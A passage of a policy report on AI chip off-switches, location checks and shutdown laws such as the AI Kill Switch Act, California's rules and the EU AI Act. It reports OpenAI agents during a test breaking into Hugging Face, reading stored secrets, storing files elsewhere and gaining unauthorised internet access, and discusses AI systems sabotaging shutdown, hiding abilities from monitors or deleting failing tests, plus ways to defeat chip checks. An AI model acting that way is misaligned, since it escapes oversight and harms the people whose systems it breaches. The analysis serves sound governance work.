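An AI system might also try to intercept the message. Forzani tried hiding it in ordinary sentences, but a perplexity test could detect them. The chip also has to store a secret key, which an attacker might try to extract.

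In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing the chip instead of stopping it because, they argue, a full shutdown disrupts harmless programs and creates a single point of failure. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and reduced its shared cache, a small store of frequently used data, to one eighth of its normal capacity. Performance fell by 80% while the model was reading a prompt but hardly changed while it was writing an answer. Making the cache respond more slowly reduced performance during writing but hardly affected reading.

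An operator could therefore choose which stage to slow, but the hardware would not detect whether the prompt was dangerous. Ma and Forzani leave that to other tools. At one fifth of its normal speed, an agent would take about five hours to do an hour's work, which would give staff more time to investigate. The agent might still do serious damage if they responded slowly.

### How ready the designs are

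Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware and rates each as currently deployable, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. The enforcement methods that are ready now are mostly administrative, such as a cloud provider suspending a customer's account or a government restricting chip exports.

The table compares the designs. Its ratings for the first four are Ansari's.

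| Design | Who holds the keys | What it can distinguish | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded off-switch | A regulator, or several governments together | Nothing; it permits or stops any use | Needs research and development |
| Firmware licensing | The regulator signs licences; the manufacturer signs the firmware | Nothing; it permits or stops any use | Near-term if it uses existing security features; needs research to resist determined attackers |
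| Offline licensing in hardware | A regulator | Nothing in the basic version | Needs research and development |
| FlexHEG | Whoever has the power to set the rules, from the owner to a group of governments | Types and sizes of computation, but not their purpose | Needs research and development |
| External trusted monitor | The monitor, with a secret key also on the chip | Whatever the monitor can detect; the switch itself stops or slows the chip | Forzani verified the circuit design for two small graphics chips |

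Ansari rates an idea as "research" if it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, so a chip maker or intelligence agency may have got further in private. Even so, they suggest reading Petrie's 2024 estimate of a year for firmware narrowly. A year might be enough to make licensing work for cooperative owners, but making it resist a government that has the chips in its own laboratory is much harder.

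Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The full version now looks very unlikely to meet that date, since there was no prototype in April 2026. Ansari expects the most important on-chip mechanisms to take six to eight years or more, including the time for new chips to spread.

### Keys, connections and factories

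Anyone who stole the authoriser's private key could issue unlimited licences. In the embedded design, the matching public key is permanently built into the circuit, so the authoriser could not change it on chips already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage from one theft.

Losing the keys would be just as serious, because no chip could ever get another licence. Backups help, but each copy could be stolen. Requiring several parties to sign can reduce both risks. If five authorities each held a key and any three could approve a licence, a thief would need three keys, and the chips could keep running after two were lost. But if three authorities lost their keys or refused to sign, every chip would stop.

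Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection or arrange another way to deliver new licences. But a chip with a three-day licence could run for up to three days after the authoriser decided to stop it, and AI agents can act much faster than that. In July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets within hours.

The minute-by-minute signal that Mark Nitzberg described would stop a chip much faster, but with that design even a brief network failure would also stop the chip. Licences that last for days are therefore better suited to stolen chips and long halts than to an emergency under way.

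Somebody could also sabotage the switch before the chip left the factory. If the attacker is a government, Ansari considers this a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips, because one hidden change to the design could affect a whole production run. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a random sample of chips. Inspectors might need to examine only one chip if the saboteur had altered all of them, but if one in a hundred were altered, inspectors would need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance of including an altered one, and they would still have to recognise the change.

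*AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that current standards for tamper-resistant hardware, including enclosures, were not explicitly designed for attacks by well-funded governments. Leading firms estimate that suitable protection would take 18 months to four years to develop.

Ansari argues that the protection can be imperfect as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and criminals, and leaves evidence that inspectors can find if a government tampers with its own chips. This is a reasonable standard for countries that admit inspectors, but inspectors can't find evidence of tampering on chips kept in a secret location.

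### The chips already in use

New chips with an off-switch would join a large stock of chips without one. Suppose every new chip has the switch from a certain date, and the world's total AI computing power doubles every year. The older chips' share of that power would halve each year, so chips with the switch would provide 50% of it after one year, 75% after two and 87.5% after three.

More generally, if the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year, coverage after *t* years is

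1 − 1/*g*ᵗ.

| Years after switched chips go on sale | Stock grows 1.5 times a year | Stock doubles each year | Stock grows 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 56% | 75% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 87.5% | 94% |

Doubling is currently a cautious assumption. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates on its *AI chips* page that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total stock would eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI separately estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the past year. But sales were growing about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs that growth may be slowing further, though they are not statistically significant.

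The calculation also assumes that no old chips are retired. Retirements would raise coverage, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* suggests that they currently make little difference because recent purchases are so much larger than earlier ones. New chips take time to install, so coverage among chips in use would be somewhat lower than the table shows.

The assumption that every new chip has a switch is much less certain. Governments would have to decide which chips need one and whether to exempt the graphics cards in home computers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves both questions open. Some manufacturers or countries might refuse to take part, to protect their sovereignty or attract customers. If 10% of new computing power came without the switch, coverage after three years would be 79% instead of 87.5%, and it could never exceed 90%.

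Coverage also starts to grow only when the new chips go on sale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading designs might take one to four years once manufacturers begin. If manufacturers began now and the stock of chips kept doubling every year, the switch would cover 87.5% of the stock in four to seven years. Companies would keep buying chips without the switch until the new ones appeared, and by then the stock of chips without it would be two to sixteen times as large as today's.

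Even when a high percentage of computing power has a switch, a large amount can remain without one. In the example, the stock without switches stays at 1 however many new chips companies buy. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million. So even if every chip sold since then had a switch, the chips without one would have more than five times the computing power those three companies had at the end of 2025.

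Those chips are spread among many owners, and secretly gathering enough of them would be difficult. They also become less useful for training the most capable models. Petrie and Aarne, using an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, estimate that this takes 2.7 to 3.9 years from the launch of a new generation. But running a copy of an existing model takes far fewer chips than training a new one, and old chips could keep running such copies until they wore out. A firmware update could bring some of these chips under control if their owners agreed to install it.

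## Should AI chips be required to carry an off-switch?

Chip owners have little reason to want a switch that somebody else controls, and a manufacturer that added one would probably lose customers to a rival that hadn't. Off-switches will therefore probably become common only if governments require them. No US law required them in early December 2026, although Congress was considering a defence bill that would make companies track the AI chips they export.

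A government can make companies report where a chip is, restrict who may buy or rent it, or require a means of disabling it. It could adopt any one of these rules without the others, but people debating chip controls often fail to distinguish them.

| Requirement | What it achieves | What it leaves undone | US position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a chip's location | Shows that an exported chip may have left its approved site | The chip keeps working | In the defence bill, which is not yet law |
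| Restrict buying or renting | Keeps chips from some customers | Chips that a customer already owns keep working | Export licences in force; tighter limits in the defence bill |
| Be able to disable a chip | Stops the chip after its sale | Somebody still has to decide when to use it | No requirement |

### The case for a requirement

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early and detailed case for on-chip licences in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). Its main concern was smuggling. Export controls apply when a company sells a chip and do little once the chip has reached the wrong buyer. A government worried about smuggling has to restrict sales widely, which costs American companies business and encourages other countries to build supply chains without them. If chips needed a periodically renewed licence, the government could allow sales to more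 countries and stop renewing the licences of smuggled chips.

CNAS also argued that much of the technology already exists. iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Because a few allied countries make the most advanced AI chips, a small group of governments could arrange for every such chip to carry a switch. They could have it installed now and leave it unused until they needed it.

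However, CNAS warned that commercial versions of these features could not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It proposed starting with firmware licences on chips going to countries with a high risk of smuggling. Manufacturers would then design chips so that tampering leaves visible traces, and eventually try to prevent tampering altogether. The government would encourage this work by promising export market access to companies that built the required features, and by offering a public prize for finding flaws in today's chips.

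Tim Fist, who co-wrote the report, returned to the subject in a December 2024 working paper with Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri. CNAS's announcement of the paper still emphasises export controls, which buyers can evade through shell companies, and mechanisms that balance security with privacy and competitiveness. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have since argued, also for CNAS, that the United States should rent AI chips to China instead of selling them. Renting achieves some of what an off-switch would, because the chips' owner can cut off a customer without any special circuit. By September 2026 Axios was presenting the 2024 licence idea as "the proposed ultimate kill switch", a much more ambitious use than catching smugglers.

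### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". When researchers found the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors, governments and companies hurried to fix them, and Nvidia thinks it would be perverse for a government to require a new one.

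The danger depends on the design. If a chip shuts down on command, anyone who steals the secret that authorises the command can shut it down too. With a keep-alive chip, a thief who steals the signing key can keep chips running but can't use the key to turn them off. To do that, an attacker would have to block renewals until the licences expired, perhaps by disabling the authority that signs them. Supporters answer that several parties should sign jointly, so that no single theft or breakdown could compromise the system. Joint signing protects well against theft, but not against a mistake in the licence-checking circuit, which nobody could repair on chips already sold.

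Nvidia also warns that a faulty switch could stop systems that use its processors, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. Most of these examples don't apply to the CNAS proposal, which called for licences mainly on specialised data-centre chips. But hospitals and airports also use data centres, so supporters propose licences that last long enough to outlast an outage, although longer licences also delay an emergency stop.

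Nvidia's complaint about ownership is harder to answer. Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature because the phone's owner controls that feature. Persistent firmware already exists. In the discussion under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a reader quotes the marketing for Absolute Persistence, security software that its maker says is embedded in the firmware of more than 600 million devices and survives attempts to remove it. But somebody has to activate that product. CNAS rejects secret back doors, and buyers of chips licensed under its proposal would know about the licence. If the law required the licence, however, they could not refuse it, so they would have only part of what Nvidia means by consent.

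Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to check the industry's claims about what is feasible, though it doesn't make these arguments wrong. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an interview Representative Bill Foster gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course" the company could do the tracking his bill requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the same requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is weak evidence because he has nothing in writing and wants the bill to pass, and it concerns only tracking.

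### China's questions and foreign buyers

Nvidia wrote its statement while suspected of having already built what it condemned. After the United States lifted export restrictions on Nvidia's H20 AI chip, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain whether the chips had hidden access points, as Kicevski (2025) reports in *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*. In the company's blog post, chief security officer David Reber Jr. denied that they did. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes the post as an effort to reassure regulators and the public.

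In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. It could also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America. China continued to object, and in July 2026 it denounced American plans to add new chip controls to the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

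The episode supports Nvidia's warning that suspicion of a switch can damage trust in American chips. It also suggests that leaving out the switch doesn't prevent the suspicion. A buyer cannot easily confirm that a chip with tens of billions of transistors contains nothing hidden, so a manufacturer's denial does little to remove doubt. Supporters of switches reply that manufacturers should publish the design and let buyers' own experts take sample chips apart. That would help a buyer confirm that the switch does only what its makers claim, but it wouldn't reassure a buyer who objects to the US government being able to use it.

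Joint signing could help with that, depending on who holds the keys. Suppose a licence needs three signatures out of five. If the United States holds two keys, the other three holders can keep a customer's chips running even if it objects. If it holds three, it can cut the customer off alone, because the remaining two holders can't issue a licence without it. The United States therefore can't keep the power to shut off chips by itself and also promise foreign buyers that it won't have that power. CNAS mentions licences from the manufacturer or a regulator, and many foreign buyers would regard either as American control.

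How much this would cost Nvidia depends on the buyer. Distrust in China matters less while the US government forbids sales there. It matters more in countries that are allowed to buy American chips but could later choose Chinese ones. CNAS hoped a switch would allow more sales to these same countries.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia cites the example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications strongly but let the government decrypt them through key escrow, in which officials keep copies of the keys. Nvidia argues that Clipper had fundamental flaws, created a central target for attackers and undermined users' confidence.

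The best-known flaw, however, helped users escape government surveillance rather than helping criminals listen in. Each Clipper chip sent a block of data that allowed the authorities to find the right key, and the receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum, a short number that guards against errors. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could try made-up blocks until one passed, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average (2¹⁶). The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the government couldn't read.

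An off-switch could fail as Clipper did if owners found an easy way to pass the licence check. Petrie's embedded design rules out the guessing that defeated Clipper, but owners might find another way.

The two also differ in the harm a failure can cause. Anyone who obtained a Clipper user's key could read private messages, including recorded ones, and nobody could make those messages secret again. A licence key gives no access to the data on a chip. The greater risk with an off-switch is that chips stop when they shouldn't. That can be very harmful, but the chips work again once they get a new licence.

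Clipper is a better warning about trust. The government classified Clipper's encryption method, so outside experts could not examine it freely, whereas Petrie has published the outline of the off-switch design. Clipper's planners also split each key between two agencies, but both belonged to the US government, so the split gave foreigners no reason to feel safer. A joint-signing scheme with only American signers would have the same defect.

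Customers who disliked Clipper could also choose other encryption. Buyers of the most advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives. This makes an off-switch requirement easier to enforce for now, but the requirement might give China and others a stronger incentive to develop competing chips.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act is meant to detect and prevent the smuggling of chips to unauthorised countries and users, according to *Action Alert* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* reports that the bill's sponsors introduced it in May 2025 and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0. The bill's original House text (2025) also suggests that exporters could benefit, since better security might allow larger and faster shipments.

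The most detailed version is an amendment to the House defence bill that Bill Huizenga, one of the sponsors, offered in June 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre AI chips. The term covers inspections at the customer's site, periodic declarations by a reliable company that it can account for its chips, location checks by "ping", and other methods that the department finds convincing.

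In a ping check, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away. The check fails, however, if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from another machine near the server.

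The other methods depend more on good faith. A company's declaration is only as reliable as the company. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that inspections need only be "periodic", so a smuggler might know when to move chips back into place. Rehman adds that nuclear inspectors make surprise visits for this reason. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. The government would also have few people to check declarations or carry out inspections. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that the bill would create work for ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

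Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip work only in permitted places. The text requires no physical changes to hardware for location checks and does not apply to chips inside the United States.

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid Nvidia probe* (2026) reports that the bill takes language from the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it would give businesses new duties to track their chips, give Congress a role in approving advanced chip exports,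 and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told them that the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House could vote that week.

The ban and the remote-access licences restrict who may buy or rent chips. American exporters already need a licence to sell advanced AI chips abroad, and CBO notes that the government does not presume that applications should be approved. None of the provisions that Shepardson and Freifeld describe would let an official disable a chip.

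### Are location checks a step towards a switch?

Location checks and keep-alive licences can use much of the same technology. Both work best with a chip that can prove its identity, firmware that the owner can't alter, and a trusted server for the chip to contact. CNAS also expected a licensing scheme to need a way to track who owns each chip. If chips already contacted a server every day to confirm their location, a manufacturer might need only another firmware update to make them stop working when the server didn't respond.

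Huizenga's text leaves some room for an off-switch requirement. Within two years of the law's passage, the Commerce Department would have to assess stronger mechanisms, including ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips, and it could require some of them up to two years later. If Congress passed this wording in December 2026, those requirements might not arrive until the end of 2030. Under the kill-switch clause, the law cannot be read as ordering the department to require a kill switch. But the clause does not expressly forbid the department to require one, and a separate clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. A company would probably challenge such a requirement in court, citing the kill-switch clause as evidence of what Congress intended.

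The same law could also make a switch less likely. Companies that relied on inspections and declarations would not need to build any of the shared machinery. If tracking reduced smuggling, it would weaken CNAS's main argument for licences. For export control, location checks are therefore a partial and much less drastic substitute for a switch.

Location checks are no substitute for an off-switch when the aim is to stop a dangerous AI system. In July, OpenAI's agents were running in the company's own research clusters, where a location check would have found every chip in its proper place. Huizenga's text would not apply to American developers' data centres at home anyway. The checks would be more useful for a halt across several countries, because inspectors could compare the chips they found with a record of where the chips should be. Rehman wants the Commerce Department to keep such a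 record for this reason, but both the committee's version and Huizenga's amendment make it optional.

Location checks are also much closer to being ready. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which draws on a workshop of specialists from several fields, calls for further research before anyone can rely on chip mechanisms at scale. A legal requirement would also need a precise standard. CSIS's *Trusted Chips* notes that the European Chips Act calls for "trusted" chips, although the term still lacks a clear definition. A legislature that required an off-switch today, without a tested design, would have to accept whatever manufacturers could build by the deadline. It could sensibly pay for prototypes and for outside experts to attack them first, but each year of testing adds to the number of chips without a switch.

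## What would shutdown laws require, and how far would they still rely on the developer?

A government can also require a developer to build a way to stop its AI system, and to use it when ordered, without specifying the hardware or other engineering details. The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It is still in committee.

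### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill would apply to companies whose AI systems took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Monique Bhargava expects few companies to reach that figure. She adds that the bill is broader than existing state safety laws because it also covers companies that build products on somebody else's frontier model.

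Revenue is a poor measure of danger. A company that started selling its first powerful model in January 2027 would have no revenue from the year before, so the bill would not apply to it until 2028, however capable the model was. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which would run the scheme, could correct this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of passage and every year after that. Rep. Ted Lieu said in an article republished by his office that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models.

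### What a company would have to build

DHS would also have 90 days to write rules on shutdown. The rules would require each company to maintain the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

News reports often add slowing the system to this list. Under the bill, slowing is one of several graduated measures that DHS must consider but need not require. Others include disabling a single capability, reducing the system's computing power, and moving anything that depends on the system to an earlier version or to a backup, which would probably matter most to a hospital.

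The bill does not define "shut down" or mention training runs among the abilities it requires, so a company could argue that it only has to be able to stop a finished system. Companies might also have to build a shutdown mechanism before they could read the government's advice on how to do it. DHS would have 180 days to publish its voluntary standards, and the binding rules are due three months before that deadline.

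The bill doesn't require a company to test its switch or show that it works before an emergency, although DHS could add this in its rules. A separate clause excuses any "technical defect" that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. If the switch failed the first time DHS ordered its use, the company might be able to call the failure a defect, repair it and owe nothing.

### From incident to audit

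A company would have to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

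Under the bill's definition of loss of control, only unintended conduct has to cause harm to count. Read literally, the definition could include a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a system that gains access to its own weights, and a court might use them to read the definition more narrowly.

DHS could issue an order only after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident "has occurred". A strong suspicion would not be enough. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where it could, and confirm to DHS that it had complied.

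DHS would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or technical records. This duty is the bill's biggest improvement on the EU AI Act, in which Perez found no such requirement.

A company would have 48 hours to ask DHS to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. DHS would have five days to answer, and if it didn't, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

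| Task | What the developer does | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Reports incidents it becomes aware of | Can investigate and demand documents, but does no monitoring of its own |
| Decide | Can stop its system at any time | Can order a stop after an incident |
| Carry out | Stops the system | Has no switch of its own |
| Verify | Confirms that it has complied | Must check the confirmation |

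Detection would depend most on the developer's good faith. The bill does not require companies to monitor their systems, and the 15 days begin only when a company knows about an incident, so a company that monitored less would have less to report. DHS could give orders only to companies covered by the bill. In July, OpenAI's agents stored files with another firm, and DHS could not have ordered that firm to remove them unless the firm also met the bill's thresholds.

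### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points to two reasons the bill might not have applied to it. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. OpenAI had also never offered the main model involved to customers.

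Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because a developer that had to report every weakness it found this way, and risk a shutdown order each time, would have a reason to test less.

There is still a good argument that the bill would apply. It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing". The bill doesn't define that phrase, and it might include a test that got out of control. But nobody had made Hugging Face part of the test, so breaking into the company hardly seems part of the test's structure.

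The bill may apply even though the main model was unreleased. It defines a covered system only by the cost of the computing power used to develop it, while sales and revenue are part of the definition of a covered company. If OpenAI qualifies because of the models it sells, its duties arguably extend to all its models that meet the cost threshold, including internal ones. On a narrower reading, the duties apply only to the systems that earn the revenue. Even then, they could cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the attack and which customers were already using.

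Lieu told Reuters that the bill addresses a model that "has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails", as Rozen (2026) reports in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*. That supports the broader reading. However, the copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting date of July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so whoever wrote the testing exclusion was probably not thinking of the incident. The broader reading still seems better for the attack itself, but a company facing a large fine would argue for the narrower one. Congress could settle this by stating that the exclusion ends once a system reaches a machine outside the test.

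A report would also have had to arrive early enough to help. If OpenAI's staff had recognised the activity they traced on June 27 as an incident, they could still have waited until the deadline to report it. Moran's second bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, sets a seven-day deadline, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours. California's advisers recommended 48 hours in November, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

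| Deadline | Report due | Compared with the start of the break-in on July 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | June 29 | 12 days before |
| 72 hours | June 30 | 11 days before |
| 7 days | July 4 | 7 days before |
| 15 days | July 12 | 1 day after |

With a 15-day deadline, the government could have learned of the problem while the attack was under way. But the on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the test, might not have reported anything under any of these rules.

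The bill might more easily have covered the agents' unauthorised internet access during training, which OpenAI noticed around May 26. The exclusion for testing would not obviously apply to training, but whether the event counted would depend on whether the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI had not intended. If it did count, a report would have been due by about June 10.

A DHS order would probably not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because nobody knew which company to send it to until the attack was over. The audit might have been more useful, since an inspector might have found the version of the research model that OpenAI's staff missed until July 29.

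### What defying an order would cost

The maximum fine for most violations would be $2 million a day. For defying a shutdown order it would be $20 million a day, and over a year that comes to

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion.

If a system earns more than $7.3 billion a year, its owner would lose more revenue each day by shutting it down than it would pay in fines for leaving it on. OpenAI put its annualised revenue above $20 billion at the end of 2025, or about $55 million a day, which is nearly three times the maximum daily fine.

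Lost revenue overstates what a stop costs, since a company that isn't answering users' requests also needs less electricity and rented computing power. If the savings come to a share *c* of revenue, the fine is larger than the loss only when annual revenue is below

$7.3 billion ÷ (1 − *c*).

If savings equal half the revenue, the break-even point is $14.6 billion. An order might also cover only one of a company's models, in which case some customers would switch to another of its models instead of leaving.

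The fine would deter smaller companies much more strongly. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum the bill covers, would take in about $1.4 million a day and could face a daily fine nearly fifteen times as large. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would avoid this imbalance. The EU's maximum, 3% of annual turnover, equals about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that would be $600 million, which the American fine would reach after 30 days of defiance.

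Before imposing the fine, DHS would also have to give the company notice, offer it a hearing, and consider its good-faith efforts to comply.

A court case might be a stronger threat. DHS could refer a violation, or one it believed was imminent, to the Attorney General, who could ask a federal court for "appropriate relief". A judge could order the company to stop the system. If the company disobeyed, the judge could hold it in contempt of court, impose further fines and jail individuals. Few executives would risk that to keep a product running longer. But going to court takes time, and the company's own engineers would still have to stop the system.

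### California and New York

Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training a model that cost more than $100 million. A full shutdown included stopping the training and every copy and modified version under the developer's control. Operators of large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down their customers' AI work. H.R. 9917 does not clearly require the ability to stop training, and it puts no shutdown duty on companies that only rent out computing power.

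Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He announced the same day that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" (Governor of California, 2024). Their report led to SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025.

SB 53 has no shutdown clause. It has required large developers to adopt safety frameworks since January 1, 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26*. They must publish these frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law penalises a developer that breaks its own framework, so a published promise to pause can become a legal duty. But the developer writes the promise and can change it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about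 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents, and it sets up a state office to oversee them. It doesn't require developers to build a shutdown switch, and it doesn't let officials order a shutdown.

Newsom returned to the idea after the summer's break-ins, signing an executive order on September 18. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) directed state agencies to recommend how the law could require a kill switch, but it placed no new duty on AI companies. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the agencies had until November 16. They also had to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to those that companies must report, which suggests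 that SB 53 did not clearly cover a case like the one at Hugging Face.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the recommendations California published on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised the agencies, had earlier proposed stopping models by removing them from a national register.

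Under California's plan, the state could shut down a dangerous AI system if the company refused to contain it, Lost Coast Outpost reports. The developer would get the first chance to act, and the state would have to know both that the system was dangerous and that the company had refused. H.R. 9917 does not require DHS to wait for a refusal. However, California's plan does more to prepare for an emergency, because developers would have to demonstrate in advance that they could shut their models down.

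California's plan would also rely less on auditors that developers choose. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Under the recommendations, state officials could assign the auditors instead. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that was not independent enough.

### Two European powers

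Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to run critical infrastructure, to have a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings them safely to a halt. The developer has to build the button, but the people who oversee the system, who usually work for the business using it, decide when to press it. An experimental model in its developer's own laboratory would not usually count as high-risk.

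The original law applied Article 14 to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Since August 2, 2026, Article 93 has let the Commission make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the developer could keep running it in its own laboratory or for customers elsewhere. H.R. 9917 would let DHS order the company to stop inference altogether. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the Commission's power as the authority that the American bill is still trying to create.

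The European power may also not cover unreleased models, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. According to The Next Web, nobody outside the Commission knows whether it has used Article 93, because its AI Office publishes nothing about the article's use.

| Measure | What it requires | Who could order a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
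|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to stop inference, cut off access and shut down | DHS, after an incident | In a House committee |
| California's recommendations | Verified shutdown procedures | The state, if the company refuses to act | Not yet law |
| SB 1047 | Ability to stop training and all copies the developer controls | A court, if the state sued | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Published safety framework and incident reports | Nobody | In force since January 2026 |
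| RAISE Act | Published safety procedures and incident reports | Nobody | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stop button on high-risk systems | The people overseeing the system | Originally due in August 2026; Commission proposed a delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Restriction, withdrawal or recall when the Commission requires it | The Commission, for the EU market | In force since August 2026 |

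### Rival bills and the politics in Washington

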